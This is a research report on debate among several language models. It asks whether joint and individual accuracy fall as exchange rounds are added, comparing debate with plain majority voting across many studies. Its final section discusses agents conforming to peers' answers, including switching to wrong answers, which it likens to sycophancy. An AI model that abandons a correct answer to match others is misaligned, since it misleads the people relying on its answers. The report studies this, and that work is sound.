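# Conversation Length and Conformity in Debates Between Language Models: Does Accuracy Fall as Rounds Are Added?

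## What happens in a debate between language models, and what is a round?

Multi-agent debate combines the answers of several language models into one. Each model first answers a question alone. It then reads the others' answers and revises its own, repeating this step one or more times, and a majority vote decides the group's answer. The models need no special training, and no human takes part. Researchers have applied the method to arithmetic, school mathematics, medical exam questions, chess moves and short biographies, in the hope that models that make different mistakes will correct one another.

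Many experiments have found that extra exchanges of answers bring the models closer together without making the group right more often, and sometimes make it right less often. These results contradict the earlier expectation, from 2023, that if one exchange helps, several should help more, or at worst waste some computing. Checking this requires attention to how each experiment was run, because two experiments that both report "three rounds" may have run debates of different lengths.

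An agent is one language model instance in a debate, with its own prompt and its own answer. The agents are often all copies of the same model, but they still disagree because a model chooses each word partly at random. In a round, every agent reads other agents' answers and then revises its own. Round 0 is each agent's first answer, given before it reads any others. Most of the round-by-round measurements come from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) or from models of the GPT-4o class, and as of late 2026 both groups are much weaker than the strongest systems.

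### One sum, three agents

The standard procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Its simplest task was a sum of the form a + b×c + d − e×f, with random whole numbers up to 30. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. The conference version, which has the same title (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), includes an example in which three agents work on 3 + 7×9 + 19 − 21×18, where the right answer is −293.

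In round 0 each agent gets only the arithmetic problem. The three answers are 378, −351 and −357, all wrong (378 happens to be 21×18, the last product alone). A vote at this point would produce no majority. In Du and colleagues' released code, a tie goes to the first answer in the list, so the group would have answered 378.

In round 1, the software pastes the other two agents' responses, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt. It adds the request "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice, can you provide an updated answer?" The first two agents then answer −293 and the third answers 19, so the vote gives −293.

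No agent had the right answer in round 0, so the two that reached it cannot have copied it from another agent. Du and colleagues stress such cases because a method that only spread an existing correct answer would add little to a vote. Another of their examples shows why a further round might be useful. Two agents count the gems in a treasure chest. The first answers 225 and the second answers 595, which is correct. After one exchange, the first agent corrects its number of rubies but keeps a mistake about the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 only in round 2.

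*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses $N$ for the number of agents, $T$ for the number of rounds, and $y_{i,t}$ for the answer of agent $i$ at round $t$. The independent answers are $y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0}$. At round $t$, agent $i$ reads answers from round $t-1$ and produces $y_{i,t}$. The vote is then taken over $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}$. In the sum above, $N = 3$ and $T = 1$, and the third agent changed its answer from $y_{3,0} = -357$ to $y_{3,1} = 19$.

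### The original curve

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time on a hundred such sums, and three agents were right 81.8% of the time after one round of exchange. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the figures were 77.0% and 85.0%.

It is fairer to compare debate with a vote among agents that never talk. In the 2023 version of the paper, that vote got 69.0% of the sums right. Du and colleagues revised the figure to 75.0% in 2024, using six independent answers per sum so that the vote took about as much computation as three agents answering twice. Debate then led by 6.8 points. This result is promising but not very precise, since the reported errors were 3.9 points for the vote and 2.3 for the debate.

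Du and colleagues then tested longer debates. With three agents on the arithmetic task, accuracy rose with each added round, but in the 2023 version they wrote that going beyond four rounds gave much the same accuracy as four. They count the independent answers as the first round, so the curve levels off at round 3 if the count starts after those answers. The 2024 version still reports the rise but omits the sentence about levelling off. It adds that the model's confidence in its own wording also grew with each round.

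So the expectation that longer debates are better originally came from testing one model from early 2023 on one kind of arithmetic problem. In the same paper, debates sometimes converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then affirmed with confidence, and in long debates the models tended to attend only to the most recent text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues later reported in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that the standard form of debate often does worse than a simple majority vote.

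### What makes one debate longer than another

Adding a round can mean different things, depending on what the agents see. In the code of Du and colleagues, each agent sees all its own earlier answers and every batch of answers it has read, so by round 5 it works from a long transcript. The agents of Choi and colleagues see only the answers from the previous round, so their input stays about the same size however long the debate runs. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also show only the previous round, and they trim it. Each of their ten agents gets its own last answer and, from each of the other nine, a final answer, a stated confidence and a short extract of the reasoning, with the most confident agent listed first. If accuracy falls over rounds, the growing text could be the cause in the first design, but this is much less likely in the other two.

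Agents may also speak all at once or in turn. If they revise simultaneously, they all work from the same set of earlier answers, whereas if they take turns, later speakers also read what earlier speakers have just written in the same round. *When Order Matters* (2026) studies sequential debates and the bias that the first speaker introduces. If agents take turns from the first answers onward, only the first speaker answers independently, so the debate has no proper round 0 and no vote among independent answers to compare it with.

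Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, held models and prompts fixed and varied only these arrangements. Three agents of 3 to 21 billion parameters forecast the effect of 20 economic events. Agents that took turns referred to one another somewhat more often than agents that read only the previous round, but neither this difference nor the difference in how far their forecasts converged was statistically significant. Convergence did clearly change in a variant where a separate model ranked the agents and silenced the weakest for a round. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show which arrangement gets more answers right. Its recommendation that researchers report the protocol as an experimental variable still seems sound.

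Some debates run for a fixed number of rounds, and others end as soon as the agents agree. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that almost all systems have a fixed upper limit. Stopping at agreement can make a comparison of accuracy by round misleading. Suppose that agents agree on 80 of 100 questions after round 1 and are right on 72, while the other 20 questions go on to round 2 and end with 8 right. Accuracy is 90% in the debates that stopped early and 40% in the longer ones, but the extra round need not have caused any harm, because the hard questions are the ones that stay open. A fair comparison has to follow the same questions through every round.

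Debates also run longer when the agents are slower to change their answers. Du and colleagues compared two wordings of the revision prompt on GSM8K and found that agents agreed more slowly under the one that gave less weight to the others' opinions. At round 2, agreement among GPT-3.5 agents was 92.3% instead of 96.1%, and the slower debates ended with better answers. This is evidence that slower agreement helps, but it does not show that a group that already agrees would gain from another round.

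Finally, a debate needs a rule for turning $N$ answers into one. Tillmann finds three main methods in the literature: a majority vote, a consensus rule (the debate ends when no agent disagrees with a proposed answer) and a judge, meaning a further model that decides. Some systems use consensus where it exists and a vote or a judge where it does not. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, treat the decision rule as a design choice to test in its own right. Debates staged to inform a separate judge are a different design. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), for example, each debater must defend an assigned answer.

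### How papers count rounds

Papers differ in where they start counting rounds. Choi and colleagues use $T = 0$ for a vote without debate, so their $T$ is the number of exchanges. Like Du and colleagues, Bertalanič and Fortuna call the independent answers round 1, so their three-round debates contain two exchanges. *Silent Dissent* (October 2026) calls the independent answers round 0.

| Source | Name for the independent answers | Length as reported | Last round, counting from 0 |
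|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, main results | round 1 | 2 rounds | round 1 |
| Du and colleagues, where the curve levels off | round 1 | 4 rounds | round 3 |
| Choi and colleagues, longest debates | T = 0 | T = 5 | round 5 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | round 1 | 3 rounds | round 2 |
| Zargari Marandi, agents reading the previous round | round 1 | 2 rounds | round 1 |
| *Silent Dissent* | round 0 | 3 rounds | round 3 |

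Miscounting rounds by one matters because the debates are short. Tillmann points out that many studies report accuracy only up to three or four rounds. A miscount also changes how to read the founding result, since the 81.8% on arithmetic reported for "two rounds of debate" came after a single exchange. The rest of this report counts rounds from 0, so a round's number equals the number of times the agents have read one another.

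### Measuring a debate

This research measures accuracy in two ways. Individual accuracy is the share of questions an agent answers correctly at a given round, averaged over all agents. Joint accuracy is the share of questions for which the group's combined answer is correct. Plain voting is a majority vote over the round 0 answers, with no exchange between agents, so its score is the joint accuracy at round 0.

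A vote among several agents can be much more accurate than a single agent. Choi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A single agent got 81.4% of them right, and plain voting among five agents got 99.0%. Presumably the agents that make mistakes tend to give different wrong answers, so the right answer wins the vote even when several agents miss it.

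They can also move in opposite directions. For example, suppose five agents debate three yes-or-no questions. A flip is a change of answer between rounds. A flip from correct to wrong is harmful, and a flip from wrong to correct is helpful.

| Question | Agents correct at round 0 | Agents correct at round 1 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 helpful |
| B | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 harmful |
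| C | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 helpful |

Individual accuracy rises from 6 correct answers out of 15 (40%) to 9 out of 15 (60%), while joint accuracy falls from two questions out of three to one. Four of the five flips were helpful, but two of those were on a question the group already had right, and the other two were on a question where they were not enough to win the vote. The single harmful flip removed the correct majority on B. Oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one agent has the correct answer, rises from two out of three to all three. A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore give a wrong impression of the others.

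Flip rates need similar care. Bertalanič and Fortuna report a vulnerability rate $v$, the chance that an agent which was right at the last round is now wrong, and a recovery rate $r$, the chance that an agent which was wrong is now right. If $a_t$ is individual accuracy at round $t$, then

$$a_t = a_{t-1}(1 - v) + (1 - a_{t-1})\,r.$$

Suppose 80% of answers are right, $v$ is 10% and $r$ is 20%. A wrong answer is twice as likely to be corrected as a right answer is to become wrong, but accuracy still falls to 76% because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones. For a given $v$, agents that start out more accurate lose more right answers.

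A flip does not by itself show that the other agents caused it, because a model often changes its answer when given a second chance. Researchers control for this with self-revision (also called self-correction or self-reflection), in which an agent reconsiders its own answer without seeing any other agent's. Bertalanič and Fortuna use the same revision prompt as in the debate, keeping the agent's previous answer but removing the other agents' responses. Du and colleagues ran a version of this control on arithmetic problems, where an ensemble of self-revising agents reached 76.0% accuracy, one point above plain voting and 5.8 points below debate.

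## Does the group's accuracy fall as rounds are added?

The claim that longer debates are less accurate can mean that debate does worse than plain voting, that later rounds do worse than earlier ones, or that accuracy falls steadily with every round. These claims need separate evidence. For example, a group that scores 77% by plain voting and 70% in every round from 1 to 5 does worse by debating, but its accuracy doesn't fall between the first round and the fifth. For the small and mid-sized models that researchers have mostly tested, there is fairly good evidence that debate often does worse than plain voting, weaker evidence that later rounds do worse than earlier ones, and little evidence that accuracy falls steadily.

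### Debate against plain voting

Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of one model and compared the vote before any exchange with the vote after rounds 2, 3 and 5. Each debate used either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both from 2024. In the main version, every copy read all the answers from the previous round.

The seven benchmarks test different skills. A set of random arithmetic problems and GSM8K test mathematics. Two sets of questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, cover professional medicine and formal logic. In HellaSwag, the model has to find the most plausible continuation of a short text, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. In HH-RLHF, the model has to pick which of two replies human annotators preferred as more helpful and less harmful. The table gives joint accuracy in percent, with the number of questions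 in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen, plain voting | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Llama, plain voting | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
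| Formal logic (126) | 54.0 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| HellaSwag (300) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 78.0 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| Average | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

The averages fall for both models, but the losses are spread differently across the benchmarks. Qwen's average drops by 6.4 points between plain voting and round 5, and the two mathematical benchmarks account for about 95% of that. On the other five benchmarks, debate hardly changes Qwen's average, which is 69.1% with plain voting, 70.3% at round 2 and 68.6% at round 5.

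Llama's loss is much broader. Its accuracy is lower at round 5 than under plain voting on six of seven benchmarks, all except HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF is not very informative for either model, because it offers two options and both models score about 50%, the same as guessing.

Benchmarks of 100 to 300 questions also leave a lot of room for chance. If a method answers a share $p$ of all possible questions correctly, its score on $n$ randomly chosen ones has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. On GSM8K, Qwen's plain vote got 282 of 300 questions right and the vote at round 5 got 250. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

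$$\sqrt{\frac{0.940 \times 0.060}{300} + \frac{0.833 \times 0.167}{300}} \approx 0.026,$$

or 2.6 points. The actual difference is 10.7 points, about four standard errors, so an unlucky choice of questions is not a plausible explanation. The same calculation for the seven-benchmark averages gives the following differences in points, each with one standard error.

| Difference in average joint accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
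|---|---|---|
| Plain voting minus round 5 | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.6 |
| Round 2 minus round 5 | 3.3 ± 1.7 | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| Round 3 minus round 5 | 0.6 ± 1.7 | 0.3 ± 1.7 |

These standard errors are rough. The votes are all on the same questions, which usually makes the true error of a difference smaller, but calculating it would require the results for each question. The standard errors also don't account for the choice of model, prompt or benchmark. Still, plain voting beats a five-round debate by three to four standard errors for both models, which is solid evidence for this set-up.

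Plain voting's advantage over debate shrinks with stronger models. Choi and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two of the benchmarks. It scored 94.3% with plain voting and 93.7% at round 5 of debate on GSM8K, and 86.7% and 86.0% on HellaSwag. Three GPT-4 agents averaged 83.4% with plain voting and 82.8% at round 3 across four benchmarks. Debate didn't improve accuracy in these cases, but the losses are too small to distinguish from chance.

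#### Groups that mix strong and weak models

Copies of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so debate might work better when the agents differ. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with ten groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older and much weaker model. Alone, the models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, respectively. Each group answered 100 questions from each of CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, voting before the debate and again after round 2. They ran five repetitions with different random seeds.

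Accuracy was lower after debate than with plain voting in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task: all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The average change was −3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU, and +0.3 on GSM8K. Groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents hardly changed (−0.8, +0.8 and +0.4 points). The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

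The count of 21 out of 30 makes the result look firmer than it is. Wynn and colleagues report a standard error for every score, and if the scores before and after debate are treated as independent, only seven of the 30 changes exceed two standard errors. Five of those are losses and two are gains. No single change on CommonsenseQA passes this bar, although it would be surprising for all ten to point downward by luck. (The ten groups share questions and models, so they are not ten independent tests.)

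All five clear losses occurred in groups with at least one Mistral agent. Both clear gains were on GSM8K, in groups where one GPT-4o-mini agent debated with two weaker ones. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.8% with two Llama agents, and from 86.8% to 90.2% with one Llama and one Mistral agent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate can harm groups with weak members, but not that it harms groups of GPT-4o-mini agents. Wynn and colleagues connect the harm to harmful flips.

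#### A benchmark on which debate narrowly wins

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found something different in *M3MAD-Bench*. They compared several kinds of debate with a vote among five independent answers, using up to 500 questions from each of seven text datasets. Their version of the standard procedure, with three agents and two rounds, did slightly better than the vote for four of the five models.

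| Model | Vote among five independent answers (%) | Debate among three agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| InternLM3-8B | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 | 68.7 |

With this many questions, each difference has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, so neither debate nor the vote is clearly better for any model. Debate may have a small advantage on some tasks, but it also used at least six answers per question, compared with the vote's five. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate equalled or beat the vote for every model, while on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it did worse for every model.

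This is hard to reconcile with the large losses that Choi and colleagues measured, because both studies include Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The results differ most in mathematics. Choi and colleagues found a 32-point drop on simple arithmetic, whereas in the 2026 benchmark, debate with Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.8 points below the vote on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.6 points above it on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers.

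Some of the difference may come from how the experiments handled answers. Choi and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas Li and colleagues allowed 4,096 and used a separate model to judge whether each final answer was correct. A tight limit could cut off a long solution before the agent states its result. The results for Qwen2.5-32B suggest there may have been some such problem. As a single agent, it scored only 75.7% on GSM8K, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 87.1%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at school mathematics, so cut-off or misread answers seem a more likely explanation, though the paper does not investigate this.

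Choi and colleagues show that the way answers are extracted can change which method scores highest. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' earlier work, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent scored 66.2% on GSM8K, plain voting scored 67.0%, and debate scored 75.3% at round 2. When they told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, which is easier for software to find, the scores were 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%. Plain voting went from 8.3 points behind debate to 5.3 points ahead.

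This casts some doubt on the early successes of debate, because part of the measured gain may have come from answers that were easier to parse after an exchange. The same concern applies to measured losses. If debate changes how agents write, a change in format can be scored as a change in accuracy.

With models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, debate is often less accurate than plain voting, and the gap can be large when some agents are weak. Its size depends a lot on the task and the scoring. With GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Qwen models, the two methods are about equally accurate.

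### Later rounds against earlier ones

If a debate is less accurate than plain voting, the first exchange could account for the entire difference. Showing that additional rounds lower accuracy requires comparing a longer debate with a shorter one.

In the debates run by Choi and colleagues, average accuracy was lower at round 5 than at round 2 for both models. It fell by 3.3 points for Qwen (about two standard errors) and 1.7 points for Llama (about one). Each model's accuracy fell on five of the seven benchmarks. The averages barely changed between rounds 3 and 5. This suggests that extra rounds do some harm early on, but the evidence is much weaker than for the comparison with plain voting.

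Average accuracy also fell in a second version of the experiment, where each agent read only some of the other agents' answers (called sparse communication). Qwen's average fell from 73.3% at round 2 to 72.2% at round 3 and 71.6% at round 5, and Llama's fell from 69.9% to 67.9% and 67.5%. These debates used the same models and questions as the first version, so they are not a fully independent confirmation.

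The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. In the main results, Qwen scores 55.6% on formal logic at round 2 and 47.6% at round 5. In a later table, which compares the standard debate with modified versions, it scores 52.4% and 50.0% in what appears to be the same condition. With only 126 questions, these gaps amount to four and three questions. The figures for the sparse version also differ by one or two questions. The overall averages still decline under the second set of figures (73.3%, 71.1% and 70.8%), but the loss on formal logic between rounds 2 and 5 shrinks from ten questions to three.

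#### Cases that do not decline

In a third version, a central agent collected the others' responses and wrote the updated answer at each round. Qwen's average accuracy rose with length, from 65.5% at round 2 to 66.1% at round 3 and 66.7% at round 5. This is an exception to the pattern, but arithmetic alone produced the rise. Accuracy on arithmetic went from 43% to 55%, while the average of the other six benchmarks fell from 69.3% to 68.7%. At round 5 the group was still about ten points below plain voting. With Llama, the same arrangement fell from 60.9% to 56.7% over the rounds.

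Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy barely changed across rounds when all agents read one another: 94.0%, 93.7% and 93.7% on GSM8K, and 86.3%, 86.0% and 86.0% on HellaSwag. Under sparse communication, its GSM8K score rose from 84.3% at round 2 to 93.7% at round 3, returning to about the level of plain voting. GPT-4 scored slightly lower at round 3 than at round 1 on all four benchmarks, by half a point on average.

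Choi and colleagues also gave Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor, programmer or lawyer. On GSM8K, the accuracy of these groups fell from 80.3% at round 2 to 74.3% at round 5, while plain voting got 93.7%. On professional medicine, they got 84.2% at round 2 and 83.8% at round 5, slightly above the 82.4% for plain voting. The drop between those rounds is one question out of 272.

The tasks so far all have one short correct answer. For summaries of 30 news articles, Choi and colleagues instead measured the word overlap between the best agent's summary and a human-written one. Over three rounds, one version of this score rose from 0.269 to 0.283, while another rose from 0.181 to 0.187 and then fell to 0.185. Thirty articles are too few to draw firm conclusions from either result.

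Accuracy changed less across rounds in a study with a larger sample. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) had two agents decide whether the behaviour in a short story was socially acceptable in a given country. The benchmark has about 2,600 stories covering 75 countries, and the possible answers are yes, no and neither. The agents ran on Llama-3 8B and Google's Gemma-2 9B. If they still disagreed at the end, Gemma-2 27B read the debate and decided.

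| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 79.7 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 76.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.5 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 64.6 | 63.1 |

The group's final decisions were most accurate after one round, but their accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across rounds. The standard error of a difference is about 1.1 points, so accuracy was practically flat. Among the individual models, Llama's accuracy fell about five points between rounds 1 and 2, nearly four standard errors, while Gemma's rose slightly over the full debate. Ki and colleagues attribute most of Llama's decline to cases where it got stuck repeating itself.

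The judge may also have hidden some of the harm from extra rounds. This 27-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% without reading any debate, almost the same as the groups it judged. A final decision that relies on a stronger model can stay accurate even when one of the debaters gets worse. The study therefore shows that extra rounds brought no benefit, but it is not a close test of how they affect a majority vote.

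#### What earlier studies reported

In older studies, accuracy mostly rises early and then levels off or falls slightly. According to Tillmann's review, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy improved until the second round and then declined. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that it peaked at around four rounds and then declined slightly. Chen and colleagues (2024) saw improvements level off at about three rounds, and Pham and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy stayed high after the third round, with small fluctuations. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024), accuracy rose substantially in the first rounds, but results became unstable between rounds three and ten.

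These peaks do not all occur at the same debate length. The studies used different models and tasks and did not all count rounds the same way. Tillmann also notes that many of them report no standard errors, so some of the declines after the peak may be noise.

The choice of baseline also makes the older results look more favourable to debate. According to Tillmann, papers in this field often compare their systems only with a single agent. A debate can beat a single agent by a wide margin and improve from round 1 to round 3 without reaching the accuracy of plain voting. The Llama agents of Choi and colleagues fit this description on average: a single agent scored 62.0%, the debate at round 2 scored 69.3%, and plain voting scored 72.4%.

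#### Results from 2026

Newer measurements are mixed, and several come from short tests that researchers ran to choose the number of rounds for their main experiment.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports the clearest decline. It trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to take part in debates, but when five such agents debated problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell as the debate went on. The usual explanation, that the models have never practised debating, does not apply here. Incorrect responses were consistently longer than correct ones, and the paper suggests that they came to dominate what the agents read.

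Bertalanič and Fortuna found a smaller loss that a vote alone would not reveal. They measured oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one agent has the correct answer. For their Qwen agents, it rose from 39.7% for the independent answers to 66.3% after one exchange, which helped many groups find a correct answer that no agent had started with. It then fell slightly, to 64.5%, after a second exchange (these stages are rounds 1, 2 and 3 in the paper).

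Accuracy did not fall in other tests. In *Reading the Room* (2026), where a newcomer joins an existing group of agents, accuracy did not change significantly with more rounds, and the newcomer had made most of its gains by round 3. The pilot test in *When Order Matters* used 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Accuracy rose along with agreement up to round 4, and further rounds added little. With so few questions, a single score of 50% has a standard error of seven percentage points, although averaging over several combinations of models reduces this somewhat.

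Rounds can also help in systems with more specialised roles or training. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) reports a large gain from the first round on mathematical optimisation problems. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) reports rising accuracy when one agent reviews another's work, and *MADA-RL* (2026) reports that compact models trained to generate and criticise answers do worse with fewer rounds.

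These results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026. The clearest recent decline comes from a model with 4 billion parameters, and the most detailed tables cover models released in 2024. In those tables, stronger models tended to lose less accuracy, with GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-32B losing much less than Qwen2.5-7B. But the two stronger models also scored close to the maximum on some of the benchmarks, so debate had little room to help and few errors to spread. On harder questions, debate might reduce their accuracy more, or it might improve it.

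### Does accuracy fall steadily?

If accuracy fell steadily, each round would lower it by about as much as the one before. The average accuracy of individual agents is a good way to check this, and Choi and colleagues report it for every round from 1 to 5. The table also includes their separate result for a single agent working alone, as a stand-in for round 0. All figures are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B.

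| Benchmark | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

On the mathematical benchmarks, accuracy dropped suddenly and then levelled off. Arithmetic accuracy fell 27 points after the first exchange and about five after the second, then hardly changed. GSM8K followed the same pattern with smaller drops. Only formal logic declined round after round, while CommonsenseQA slowly improved and medicine stayed level.

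Choi and colleagues describe these curves as essentially flat, which fits their theory that an exchange leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged. That is reasonable for most of the curves from round 2 onward. But their plot starts after the first exchange, so it leaves out the largest change in the experiment, an initial drop in accuracy that matters to anyone deciding whether to hold a debate at all.

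It isn't clear why accuracy fell so much on arithmetic. The problems included a division, so many answers had decimals, and agents that rounded differently could have confused one another or caused errors in the automated scoring, but the paper does not examine this. Llama's group accuracy on the same problems rose slightly over the rounds, from 82% to 85%, so debating arithmetic does not always lower accuracy.

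A group's joint accuracy can fall even when its agents' individual accuracy stays flat. On GSM8K, Qwen's individual accuracy stayed at about 73% between rounds 2 and 5, but joint accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.3% because the vote corrected fewer of the agents' mistakes.

Kaesberg and colleagues ran much longer debates. Three agents discussed yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning, and voted after one to ten rounds. The study used Llama 3 models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version. A straight line fitted to the ten results slopes slightly downward, which Kaesberg and colleagues summarise as more rounds reducing accuracy.

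The individual points do not fit the line very well. Accuracy rose abruptly between nine and ten rounds, and nobody has explained why. This high final point pulls up the end of the fitted line, so accuracy must fall more steeply over the first nine rounds than the line shows. But the unexplained jump also suggests that the other ups and downs could be noise.

The test was not very sensitive either. Kaesberg and colleagues used 330 questions, chosen to give a margin of error of five percentage points. They repeated each condition three times, which reduces the noise from the models' random choice of words but not from the choice of questions. In the main comparison of voting methods, the 8-billion-parameter agents reached only 58.5% on StrategyQA with this kind of vote, and guessing would give about 50%, so there was little room for a decline to show up.

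The agents also took turns, and by default later speakers worked from the first speaker's draft. The curve therefore has no round 0 and can't be used to compare debate with plain voting.

Kaesberg and colleagues tested whether one additional step could recover the lost accuracy. After a debate ended, they showed agents the final answer and let them challenge it and propose a new one. This made the solution worse in about 3% of cases on StrategyQA and a reading-comprehension benchmark, and had no major effect on two knowledge benchmarks. These results don't support the idea that accuracy jumps at round ten because one more look generally helps, and they don't explain the jump.

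Li and colleagues also varied the number of rounds for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process images, on mathematical questions about pictures. Accuracy fluctuated or levelled off, with a slight decline on MATH after the first few rounds. With 500 questions and scores near 55%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a slight decline.

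Accuracy should level off once most agents agree, because few differing answers remain to cause a change. In the pilot test from *When Order Matters*, the share of questions with unanimous answers rose sharply at first and had largely stopped rising by round 4. Accuracy would fall steadily only if some process kept turning correct answers into wrong ones, even in groups that had already settled.

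Such a process could exist but be too weak for these experiments to detect. Suppose a group's true accuracy is about 80% and falls by one percentage point between two rounds. An experiment that used separate questions for each round would need about 12,800 questions per round for that loss to equal two standard errors. If it instead followed the same questions through the debate, and only 5% of them switched between right and wrong from one round to the next, about 2,000 would be enough, provided that the researchers recorded the result for each question and not only the total. Of the studies with accuracy figures for every round, only the one by Ki and colleagues has a sample that large, and in it a judge made the decision whenever the agents disagreed.

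## Do agents conform more with each round?

Many of the debates that lost accuracy lost it early, while the agents were moving towards agreement. The usual explanation is conformity, which means switching to an answer because other agents hold it, rather than through reconsideration alone. Language models, including some of the strongest of late 2026, clearly conform, but the evidence that they conform more with each round is weaker. It comes mostly from small and mid-sized models over two to five rounds. In one closely recorded experiment, accuracy collapsed in the later rounds even though almost no agent had adopted another's answer.

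### Following evidence and seeking acceptance

The comparison with people goes back to experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. A participant had to say which of three lines matched a standard line, after several confederates of the experimenter had already answered. On most trials the confederates all gave the same wrong answer, and participants sometimes went along with them even though the task was easy.

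In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. People may treat others' answers as evidence about what is correct (informational influence), or they may want to be accepted by the group or avoid conflict (normative influence).

Following others as evidence can be good reasoning. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with five options, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong options. One agent answers A and the other two answer B. The probability that B is right is

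$$\frac{0.075 \times 0.7^2}{0.7 \times 0.075^2 + 0.075 \times 0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.075^3} \approx 0.88,$$

while A is right with a probability of only 9%. An agent that cared about nothing except the right answer should switch to B.

The calculation assumes that the agents' answers are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so two matching answers are weaker evidence than they look. The problem gets worse after the agents read each other's answers. If an agent switched to B in round 1 because another agent had answered B, its new answer adds little information, and an agent that treats it as further support in round 2 counts the same evidence twice. Agents could therefore conform too much in later rounds even if they are not sycophantic.

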